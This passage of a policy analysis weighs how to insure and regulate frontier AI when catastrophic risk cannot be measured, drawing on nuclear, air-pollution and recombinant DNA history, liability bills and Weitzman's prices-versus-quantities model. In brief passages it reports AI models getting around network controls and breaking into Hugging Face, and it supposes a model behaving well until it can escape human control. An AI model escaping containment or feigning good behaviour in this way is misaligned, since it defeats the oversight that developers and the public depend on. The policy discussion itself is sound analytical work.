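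The premium can depend heavily on how the insurer combines experts' estimates. Suppose five equally weighted experts put the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. The expected loss is $10 million a year if the insurer uses the median probability and about $113 million if it uses the average. Almost 90 percent of the higher figure comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. A cautious insurer would probably use the average, so its premium would depend mostly on which experts it had consulted.

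Catastrophe models combine scenarios and probabilities. A hurricane model simulates many thousands of possible years of storms, estimates the damage each storm would do to each insured building, and applies the terms of the policies. Insurers took these models much more seriously after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when losses far exceeded what they had expected from their claims records. The models work fairly well because meteorologists have more than a century of storm records and engineers know how wind damages roofs.

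An AI catastrophe model could use evaluations where other catastrophe models use engineering. Insurers can use tests to estimate how many systems would fail after a given attack, but not how often such attacks will happen. Experts would have to guess that frequency, and simulating 100,000 years wouldn't make their guess more accurate.

Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers were pricing nuclear accidents remarkably accurately from very little data. If so, a long loss history is not essential. But reactors consist largely of pumps, valves and other parts that engineers can test separately, and their designs change slowly. The law also limited how much American nuclear insurers and operators could be required to pay.

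### A capped scheme with public backing

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Private companies had been reluctant to build nuclear power plants because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the full risk. The Act required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as private insurers would sell, then $60 million, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more.

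Nobody had to estimate the chance of an accident to set up this scheme. The $60 million was the amount insurers were willing to risk together. A government study the same year put worst-case property damage at $7 billion, more than 12 times the cap. Victims would have borne most of that loss unless Congress voted to help them.

In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with money from the industry. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, every reactor operator pays a share of the rest, up to a fixed maximum. Since operators pay after an accident, nobody has to predict how often accidents happen. Each operator also has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

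After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. An insurer they jointly own charges lower premiums to operators with good inspection results. Trout and colleagues credit this system with greatly improving safety, but government regulators also became stricter after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

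A similar scheme for AI might require each of eight developers to buy $300 million of insurance and to pay up to $1 billion after any catastrophe in the industry. Those payments and the responsible developer's policy would provide up to $8.3 billion. But a catastrophe might bankrupt the developer that caused it and make it hard for the other seven to raise money. The nuclear industry can spread the cost over dozens of reactors, and an accident at one doesn't stop the others from selling electricity.

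The government would have to cover larger losses, or leave them to the victims. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and suggest an insurer owned by the developers, with government support for losses beyond what it covers. On a $100 billion catastrophe, the hypothetical scheme would leave $91.7 billion unpaid. If one developer's yearly chance of causing it is between 1 in 10,000 and 7.5 percent, a government guarantee of the unpaid amount would be worth between $9 million and $6.9 billion a year to that developer. The government can give the guarantee without calculating its value, but taxpayers still bear the risk.

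A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst disasters. A developer that will pay $1.3 billion at most saves nothing by reducing a possible $100 billion loss to $10 billion. Legislators could partly fix this by making each developer's share depend on its safeguards, but someone would then have to measure those safeguards.

### Whether insurers will improve the measurements

Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will do much of that measuring, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Insurers have done it before. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards and wrote safety standards that later became law. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists began studying insurers' confidential records of malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less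 for insurance, and anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment also helped, but the claims records gave doctors good reasons to use it.

Cyber insurance has a much weaker record. Most cyber insurers still price largely by revenue and industry, and the US government eventually stopped waiting for them to collect the data it wanted. Competition is part of the reason, because an insurer with good claims data can earn more by keeping them private. Trout and colleagues say that insurers don't always use the exceptions to antitrust law that would let them share. Unlike electrical faults, hackers also adapt to safety measures, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

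Cyber insurers improved some customers' security. When ransomware claims surged around 2020, many insurers began to require precautions such as a second login step. They could require a precaution because customers without it were making expensive claims, even if they didn't know exactly how much it reduced losses.

AI insurers will probably learn in the same way about false statements, data leaks and other errors that produce regular claims. AIUC has more incentive to set a strict standard than a certifier that only charges a fee, because it pays claims if the standard is too weak, although it also has to attract customers. Insurers have no catastrophe claims to learn from, and their losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little financial reason to find out which is more likely.

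## Regulating before the risk can be measured: reactors, toxic air pollutants and recombinant DNA

Regulators of nuclear reactors, toxic air pollution and genetic engineering had to write rules before anyone could measure the dangers. An insurer can exclude a catastrophe whose probability it can't estimate, but these regulators had no such option. They relied largely on design rules, which require specified equipment or practices whatever the estimated risk. These three cases suggest that regulation doesn't have to wait for good measurement.

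### Reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, had no way to calculate how likely a serious accident was. In the late 1940s its safety advisers proposed keeping people at a distance that depended on the reactor's power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium site in Washington state, needed 5 miles of empty land in every direction. By the same formula, a large modern plant, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) shows that the required circles around some Hanford reactors extended past the site's borders.

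General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to estimate the probability of a disaster instead. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the chance of each and combining the results. The company gave up after eight months. Its staff couldn't think of every chain that might end in disaster, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both statistics and the reactors.

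WASH-740, a 1957 government study, gave useful figures for the consequences of a reactor accident but not for its probability. In its worst case, a reactor would lose its cooling water, the emergency cooling and the containment would both fail, and 3,400 people would die. Some of the experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission consulted guessed that the chance of this was around one in a million per reactor per year. Others refused to give a figure because doing so would suggest that the chance could be known.

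When the AEC updated the study in 1965, the projected consequences of an accident were worse because reactors had grown larger. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that a contractor supplied two estimates of the probability of a major accident. The first, from limited operating records, showed only that an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. The second relied partly on judgment and put the yearly chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

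By then the AEC had been licensing reactors for years. A company had to show that its plant's safety equipment could handle the worst accidents engineers found credible, such as the rupture of a main cooling pipe. It had to assume bad conditions and install backups. A containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, would hold in any radioactive material that escaped.

The remaining protection was the distance between the reactor and the public. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a history on a personal website, describes how an AEC official drafted a method for choosing sites. He assumed that the containment building would hold and calculated the radiation dose that people nearby would receive after the worst credible accident, allowing for the weather. The result determined how much land had to stay empty and how far out the population had to stay low.

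These rules still depended partly on probability. Designers had to plan for a loss of outside power but not for a meteor strike, which engineers judged too unlikely. But sorting accidents into credible and incredible is much easier than estimating the probability of each one, and engineers could do it with what they knew in 1957.

It also left a lot to the judgment of an agency that wanted reactors built. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a 1956 application to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside advisers said they had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before starting up. In 1966, three years after startup,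 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

Licensing slowed the industry somewhat. A construction permit took about a year to get in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Much of the delay came from a shortage of staff, because the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent in that time while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent.

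Misplaced confidence in the containment building was a more serious problem. In 1966 experts reviewing two large new reactors realized that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. The AEC decided to rely mainly on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. In 1970 and 1971 researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core 9 inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had let the original coolant escape, without reaching the core. A real core is 12 feet long and the model differed from it in other ways, so the tests didn't prove that the system would fail. But the AEC had already issued 38 construction permits for reactors of more than 515 megawatts between 1963 and 1969, when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less.

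Better measurement came from the fault tree, a diagram that engineers had developed for missiles. It starts with an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if a main pump and its backup both fail, and each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance mistake made on both, the chance is about 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high.

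Companies could easily get such calculations wrong in their own favor. Around 1970 General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down during a common type of malfunction was less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Nobody could have checked the lower figures by experience. The AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of keeping the chance of any single type of accident below 1 in 10 million a year. By the rule of three, confirming even that limit would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident.

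In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the risk of a whole plant. His study, WASH-1400, took about three years, cost several million dollars and employed nearly 60 experts. It put the yearly chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 17,000 per reactor, almost 60 times the one in a million that regulators long had in mind. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, but the rules had focused on large ruptures. The study also found that most meltdowns would do less harm than many people feared.

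In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods but concluded that it had badly underestimated its uncertainty. The panel also criticized the executive summary for comparing these rough estimates with well-measured risks such as airplane crashes. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

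Two months later, coolant escaped through a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, though it had not predicted that exact sequence. According to Wellock, official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the method gradually regained acceptance.

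It recovered slowly. WASH-1400 identified a complete loss of electric power as an important danger in 1975, but the commission didn't issue a rule on it until 1988. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using risk calculations more widely, but as a complement to the older design rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that plant owners' calculations ignored the used fuel in storage pools and that the commission had set no minimum standards for the calculations.

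### Toxic air pollutants

In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one so as to leave "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". If EPA can measure the concentration below which a chemical is harmless, it can set the limit lower than that. But for many chemicals that cause cancer, nobody could find such a concentration. The law could therefore seem to require zero emissions, which would have closed factories. To set any other limit, EPA had to estimate how many cancers would result and explain why that number was acceptable.

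In twenty years EPA listed eight pollutants and finished standards for seven of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026). The seven were asbestos, mercury, beryllium, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances. Scientific doubt was one reason for the slow pace. Many people also thought that these pollutants mainly endangered workers inside the plants, and opponents challenged many of the rules in court.

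Meanwhile, industry was emitting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic pollutants a year. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* estimates that these may have caused 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths annually. At that rate, the total over the twenty years would be 20,000 to 60,000. Rules would not have prevented all of those deaths, and the estimate relies on the same uncertain science that had delayed EPA. But because EPA could not measure the risks well, it had set no federal limits under the program for most of these pollutants.

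In 1990 Congress stopped waiting for EPA and listed 189 hazardous air pollutants itself. It told EPA to base emission limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) described the change in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*.

The rules are strictest for plants that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12 percent in their category, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best-controlled similar plant.

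Suppose a category has 50 factories. The best 12 percent are six factories, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 pounds of a solvent for each ton of product. Their average is 4, so all 50 must get down to at least that level, including two of the best six. A new factory has to reach 2, the level of the best existing one. EPA can calculate both limits without knowing how many cancers the solvent causes. These are limits on emissions rather than design rules, because a factory can choose its own equipment, but like design rules they are based on what available equipment can do and not on an estimate of harm.

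EPA has since issued standards for well over 100 categories of plants and other sources. The method made it possible to regulate quickly, but it does not account for where the pollution goes. A factory next to a school and one in the desert face the same minimum standard. If every company in an industry controls its emissions badly, the average of its best performers will be poor too. EPA has removed four substances from its list of toxic air pollutants after deciding they did not belong there, and in more than thirty years it has added only one, a solvent called 1-bromopropane.

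The law reintroduced risk measurement as a second step. Within eight years of setting a standard for large sources, EPA must check once whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must act if the lifetime cancer risk is above 1 in 10,000, need not act if the risk is below 1 in a million, and has discretion in between. EPA must also look for better control technology at least every eight years.

The estimates in this second step are still uncertain, but delay now does less damage. Before 1990, a pollutant stayed unregulated while scientists argued about its risk. Since then, large sources have had to meet the technology-based limit while the risk is still being debated.

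### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms began to worry that they might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. Nobody had seen this happen, so there were no accidents to count. A National Academy of Sciences panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended stricter precautions for types of experiment that seemed more dangerous.

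The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Time's *Doomsday* describes the lowest, P-1, as standard laboratory precautions and the highest, P-4, as ultrasecure laboratories for work such as experiments with animal tumor viruses. The guidelines also called for biological containment, the use of weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

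The committee that drafted the guidelines assigned the levels by judgment. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, joked that it succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The guidelines were binding only on NIH-funded research, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

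Within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, but they contained no procedure for it, and they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. Scientists had to get NIH's approval before changing an ongoing project. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted more experts on infectious disease. Those experts knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12, the weakened laboratory strain most researchers used, was to cause an epidemic.

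In 1977 opponents sued to stop even an experiment designed to measure the danger of recombinant DNA. Government scientists planned to put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and expose mice to them. A court let the experiment go ahead in 1978, and mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected.

The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and, unlike the original ones, included a procedure for further changes. NIH lowered the containment requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980 and exempted research with that strain in July 1981. About 80 percent of all studies used K-12, so the exemption removed most of the burden. Two prominent biologists wanted to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

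A few years without an accident could not have ruled out a rare disaster. But scientists could also explain why K-12 was unlikely to spread and test that explanation on animals, which strengthened the case for relaxing the rules. Evaluators can't yet explain in the same way why a frontier model would behave safely.

Fredrickson thought people had overreacted to the theoretical danger, but he defended the original decision to be careful, writing that "uncertainty of risk is a compelling reason for caution."

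### Conditions that helped, and whether AI meets them

Four conditions made these rules easier to write and enforce, though no case met all of them fully:

| Condition | Reactors | Toxic air pollutants | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of failure | Mostly: the fuel overheats | Yes: plants release the pollutants routinely | Partly: an organism escapes, with unknown effects |
| Equipment that inspectors can examine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
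| Few sites | Yes: 14 reactors running or under construction in 1962 | No, but the large sources stay in one place | No, but one agency funded most of the work |
| Good practice to copy | Little at first | Yes: the cleanest plants | Yes: laboratories that handled dangerous germs |

Frontier AI meets the first condition only in part. Some failures are familiar, such as someone stealing a model or an agent breaking out of its test environment. Such a breakout resembles an organism escaping from a laboratory, and a developer can isolate its test networks without knowing how likely a model is to attack them. OpenAI's models got around network controls before they broke into Hugging Face. A rule would therefore have to require stronger isolation than OpenAI had, but it would not have to specify a probability.

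It is much harder to list the ways a model could cause harm once people are using it. Nearly all the worst reactor accidents involve fuel that overheats, so cooling the fuel and sealing the building help regardless of how the accident started. A model that gives a user advice on a virus and one that steals passwords share no similar step that a developer could block. A list of worst credible accidents for AI would therefore depend heavily on who wrote it.

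An inspector could check some safeguards about as easily as an airlock, including locked server rooms, isolated networks, activity logs and a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model. An inspector could also confirm that a model had been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but couldn't see whether the training had worked. A filter on the model's answers would be easier to check than the training but harder than a locked room. The emergency cooling tests are a warning, because engineers could see all the pipes and pumps in a reactor and still not know whether the water would reach the core.

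Design rules can cover the training and internal testing of AI models much more easily than their use, because use is spread across far more sites. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they do it in data centers that are hard to hide, so inspectors could visit all of them. But millions of people use the models, and anyone can run a copy of an open-weight one.

To set a standard of good practice, regulators could copy the 1990 air pollution rule and require every developer to match the best performers. With only eight or so frontier developers, that would mean matching the average of the best five. EPA can find the cleanest factories by measuring their emissions, but an AI regulator would need evaluations to find the developers with the best safeguards. Those evaluations would only have to rank the developers. For simpler precautions, such as encrypting a model's weights, officials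 could just require what the most careful company does.

The reactor history suggests a fifth condition, that the technology should not change much faster than the rules. The assumption that containment would always hold failed when reactors grew fivefold, from about 200 megawatts to about 1,000. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing fourfold a year, a rate at which it increases fivefold in about 14 months. Some AI safety rules may last longer than that, but a regulator would have much less time than the AEC had to notice that an assumption no longer held.

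### What the rules missed

Design rules protect best against the accidents that rule-makers anticipated. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety. The plant had backup systems, as the rules required, but a single fire could damage the cables of several systems at once. Japan's Fukushima plant was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters. The 2011 tsunami was more than twice as high, and three reactors melted down.

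The air pollution program also did not cover accidents. Its limits applied to what factories released every day, and would not have prevented an accident like the one at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in 1984. The 1990 law added a separate program for accidents. Plants that hold large amounts of the most dangerous substances have to plan for a worst-case release, and owners have a general duty to identify hazards and run a safe facility. That duty covers unlisted dangers, but owners have to measure those dangers themselves.

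Regulators can also be too cautious. The recombinant DNA rules held back experiments that turned out to be harmless, and critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of making reactors slow and expensive to build. Reforms under a 2024 law and a presidential order are meant to speed up the commission's work. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find gains in efficiency but warn that careless further changes could undermine public confidence.

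In 1975 an official who had helped lead WASH-1400 used the study to review the existing reactor rules and found some stricter than necessary and others inadequate. Without the study, the commission could have tightened or loosened all its rules together, but it would have had little basis for deciding which to tighten and which to loosen.

A new design creates the same difficulty. In March 2026 the commission approved construction of Natrium, a reactor in Wyoming that has no conventional containment building. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* attacks the decision, partly because the reactor's sodium coolant can catch fire. The developer, TerraPower, relies instead on several smaller barriers, and the sodium is not under high pressure, unlike the water in an ordinary plant. Officials can't tell whether these barriers are as good from a rule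 that every reactor must have a containment building. To grant an exception, they have to estimate how the new design could fail and how much radioactive material would escape.

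## Choosing rules that need less measurement

Legislators who can't get good estimates of a model's danger can choose from several kinds of rules that need fewer estimates, such as the design rules used for reactors and laboratories. Each still leaves some measurement to a court, a regulator or an insurer.

| Rule | Measurement it removes | Measurement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | How careful the developer was | Whether the model caused the harm, and how large the damage is |
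| Required insurance or reserves | For the regulator, how likely a disaster is | How large a disaster could be; insurers still need its probability |
| Fixed security and containment practices | How dangerous each model is | Whether the practices work and whether developers follow them |
| Compute ceiling | What each model can do | Where to set the ceiling, and how much compute developers use |
| Reversed burden of proof | The government's proof of danger | The developer's proof of safety, which an official must judge |
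| Duties that tighten or lapse | A final estimate at the start | Which later evidence counts, and whether it has arrived |

### Paying without proof of carelessness

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. These activities are uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when everyone takes care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way, partly because judges and juries would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, so victims of data theft might not benefit.

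A legislature could settle the matter by statute. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A court would therefore not have to decide how dangerous the activity is. Developers that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run would pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The bill counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves:

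- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) supports the institute's product liability bill by arguing that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because the evidence of carelessness is inside the companies. The bill doesn't fully solve this problem, since plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model was defective.

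Under the strict liability bill, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, but the causal question would be simpler. In a negligence case over a computer worm, a jury may have to decide whether better safeguards would have stopped the attacker. Under strict liability, it would only have to decide whether the harm would have happened without the model. Plaintiffs would still need evidence of uplift, but not an evaluation of the safeguards.

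The 100-death threshold also makes causation harder to prove. The bill lets plaintiffs add up deaths from all of one developer's models over 12 months. Suppose they link 120 deaths to a company's chatbots, but the court finds that the chatbots did not cause 25 of them. The families of the other 95 would also lose their claims under the bill and would have to sue for negligence instead.

The bill is also less strict for open-weight models. Their developers would pay only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release, so a court would again have to ask what tests had shown, or could have shown, before release. When several developers contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Those contributions could be very hard to measure for a model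 distilled from two others, but victims would not have to wait for them to be measured.

A New York bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the models. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists it as in committee since January 2026.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes another option, a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without attributing fault. Officials would still have to decide which injuries AI caused. If every developer paid the same contribution, the scheme would also give them little reason to be careful.

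### Who knows the risk and who can pay

The standard economic comparison of liability and regulation, Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identifies four factors that determine which works better. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than the government does, while regulation is better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might do or when victims might never sue. The fourth factor is administrative cost, which usually favors liability because courts only deal with accidents that happen.

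Frontier developers know their models better than any agency does, which favors liability. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a developer owns, and victims of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell's factors therefore support liability for injuries such as those in the chatbot suits, and regulation for the largest disasters. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies don't always pay for the harm they cause.

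Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth twice that to society.

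A law could require the developer to hold a combined $60 billion in assets and insurance. If the insurer adjusted its premium to the risk, the safeguard would save the developer about $60 million a year, so the developer would probably buy it. The regulator could set this requirement without knowing that the chance was 1 in 1,000. But it would need a rough idea of how large a catastrophe could be, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) says that estimating this would probably take advances in the science of model evaluation.

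Insurers would still need the probability to set the premium, and they currently offer nothing close to $60 billion of cover. A requirement that high would effectively ban every developer that couldn't supply the money itself. A lower one would be easier to meet but would leave the public to bear more of the loss.

An insurance requirement also depends on liability. As the Institute for Law & AI comments on California's draft report point out, insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A developer that doesn't have to compensate anyone has very little to insure. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, makes developers liable for catastrophes but doesn't require them to have the money to pay.

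### Punitive damages bring the measurement back

Weil argues that strict liability makes sense "regardless of the precise magnitude of the risks involved". He is largely right about harms a developer can pay for, because the court adds up the damage afterwards. But no court could collect damages for human extinction, and liability gives a bankrupt developer no reason to avoid further harm.

Weil proposes charging developers for these disasters before they happen. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, which he calls a warning shot, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. As in his clinical-trial example, the award would depend directly on the jury's estimate of that risk.

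The sums also depend on how common warning shots are. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *N* the number of warning shots for every catastrophe. To charge developers for the whole expected loss, courts would have to award, on average,

punitive damages per warning shot = *L* / *N*

This works only when *L* / *N* is no larger than *M*, the most a developer can pay. Weil compares 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe with 10. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, 1,000 warning shots would mean $1 billion per case, which a large developer could pay, while 10 would mean $100 billion, which would probably bankrupt it. A court that assumed 1,000 when the true number was 10 would charge a hundredth of the right amount.

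Nobody can count *N*, because there have been no catastrophes to compare with the warning shots. *N* may also be smallest for the danger that worries Weil most. He points out that a model aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he suggests falling back on advance approval like that for new drugs. An official would then have to judge the model before release, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

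Courts would also need new law to base punitive damages on harm that didn't happen. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, there is no precedent for doing so, and punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes removing that requirement.

A poor estimate of catastrophic risk might still be better than none. Courts now in effect charge developers nothing for the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which is almost certainly too little. If a court used the low end of the experts' range, developers would have more reason to be careful than they do now, and the court would be less likely to bankrupt a company over a minor accident than if it used a higher estimate.

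### A price or a limit

A legislature could also tax training compute or forbid training runs above a ceiling. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) works out when a regulator who is unsure of the costs should set a price, as a tax does, and when it should set a quantity. A company facing a price adjusts how much it does once it learns its real costs, while a company under a quantity rule does the required amount whatever that costs.

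Call the amount of safety *q*, its cost *C*(*q*) and its benefit *B*(*q*). Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last and helps less. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = *σ*² × (*B*″ + *C*″) / (2 × *C*″²)

Here *σ*² measures how unsure the regulator is about the cost of an extra unit. *C*″ is how fast that cost rises as *q* increases. *B*″ is how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes as *q* increases, and it is negative because that benefit falls. A fixed quantity is better when Δ is negative, which happens when the benefit of an extra unit falls faster than its cost rises.

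Suppose each unit of safety costs a developer $1 million more than the last, and a regulator expects the tenth unit to cost $10 million and to be worth $10 million. The regulator can offer developers $10 million per unit or order them to provide 10 units. After the rule takes effect, every unit turns out to cost $2 million more than expected. A developer paid per unit stops at 8 units, while one under the order provides all 10.

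| Fall in benefit with each extra unit | Best amount | Loss with the price | Loss with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 8.7 units | $0.3 million | $1.3 million |
| $3 million | 9.5 units | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |

The price works better when benefits change slowly, because it lets the developer save money, but the order works better when a small shortfall in safety does a lot of damage. Weitzman's example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. AI would be similar if models suddenly became able to help people build weapons at some level of training compute.

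Weitzman's result doesn't support choosing a ceiling just because nobody knows how dangerous AI is. In his basic model, uncertainty about the benefits of safety harms both methods equally, so it drops out of the formula for comparing them. To justify a ceiling, legislators need some reason to think that the danger rises steeply near it, which is itself a claim about the risk.

The same paper has better arguments for a ceiling. If safety is most expensive for the most dangerous models, a price will lead developers to cut back on safety where it matters most. Weitzman's formula has an extra term for this case, which favors quantities. He also concludes that a badly chosen price can lead to disaster in more situations than a badly chosen quantity, so cautious planners who don't know how steep the curves are will often prefer a limit. Prices work best with many companies whose costs vary independently,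 but there are only a few frontier developers, and they use similar technology.

Neither method saves the regulator much research, because choosing the right price requires "exactly the same information" as choosing the right quantity. Strict liability partly avoids this problem because it works like a price that a court sets after seeing the harm. Weil's punitive damages lose that advantage because they charge for harm that nobody has seen.

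A limit on a quantity also works only as well as officials can measure that quantity. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the United States and China to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to automate AI development). Officials can at least count chips to enforce a compute ceiling, but the speed of AI research has no agreed unit. If the law had allowed Anthropic to improve its models at twice their earlier pace, METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times would not have shown whether the company was complying.

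### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. A year later Casper and colleagues objected that this position could delay rules indefinitely.

They argue, in part, that the existing evidence is biased because developers publish what suits them and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Even if those flights had been independent trials, nine successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

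Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 co-authors had industry ties that the article did not list. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it is little help in judging whether the argument is right.

Casper and colleagues' strongest point is that waiting may not produce the missing evidence. They cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing. A company that follows this advice will have less to show regulators five years from now. They therefore want governments to require the records first. Their list of 15 goals includes registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the models' risks and reporting incidents. They would also let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors.

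But they accept part of the case for waiting. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. They say limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because a mistaken one mostly creates some unnecessary paperwork.

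Bommasani's side can reply that it never asked governments to do nothing while they wait for evidence. In 2025 he and a larger group recommended that governments encourage tests before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also wanted governments to strengthen defenses that help regardless of AI, such as computer security. They can argue that an expensive restriction based on a mistaken theory of the danger may prevent nothing. They suggest agreeing in advance on which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about the risk don't have to settle that disagreement first.

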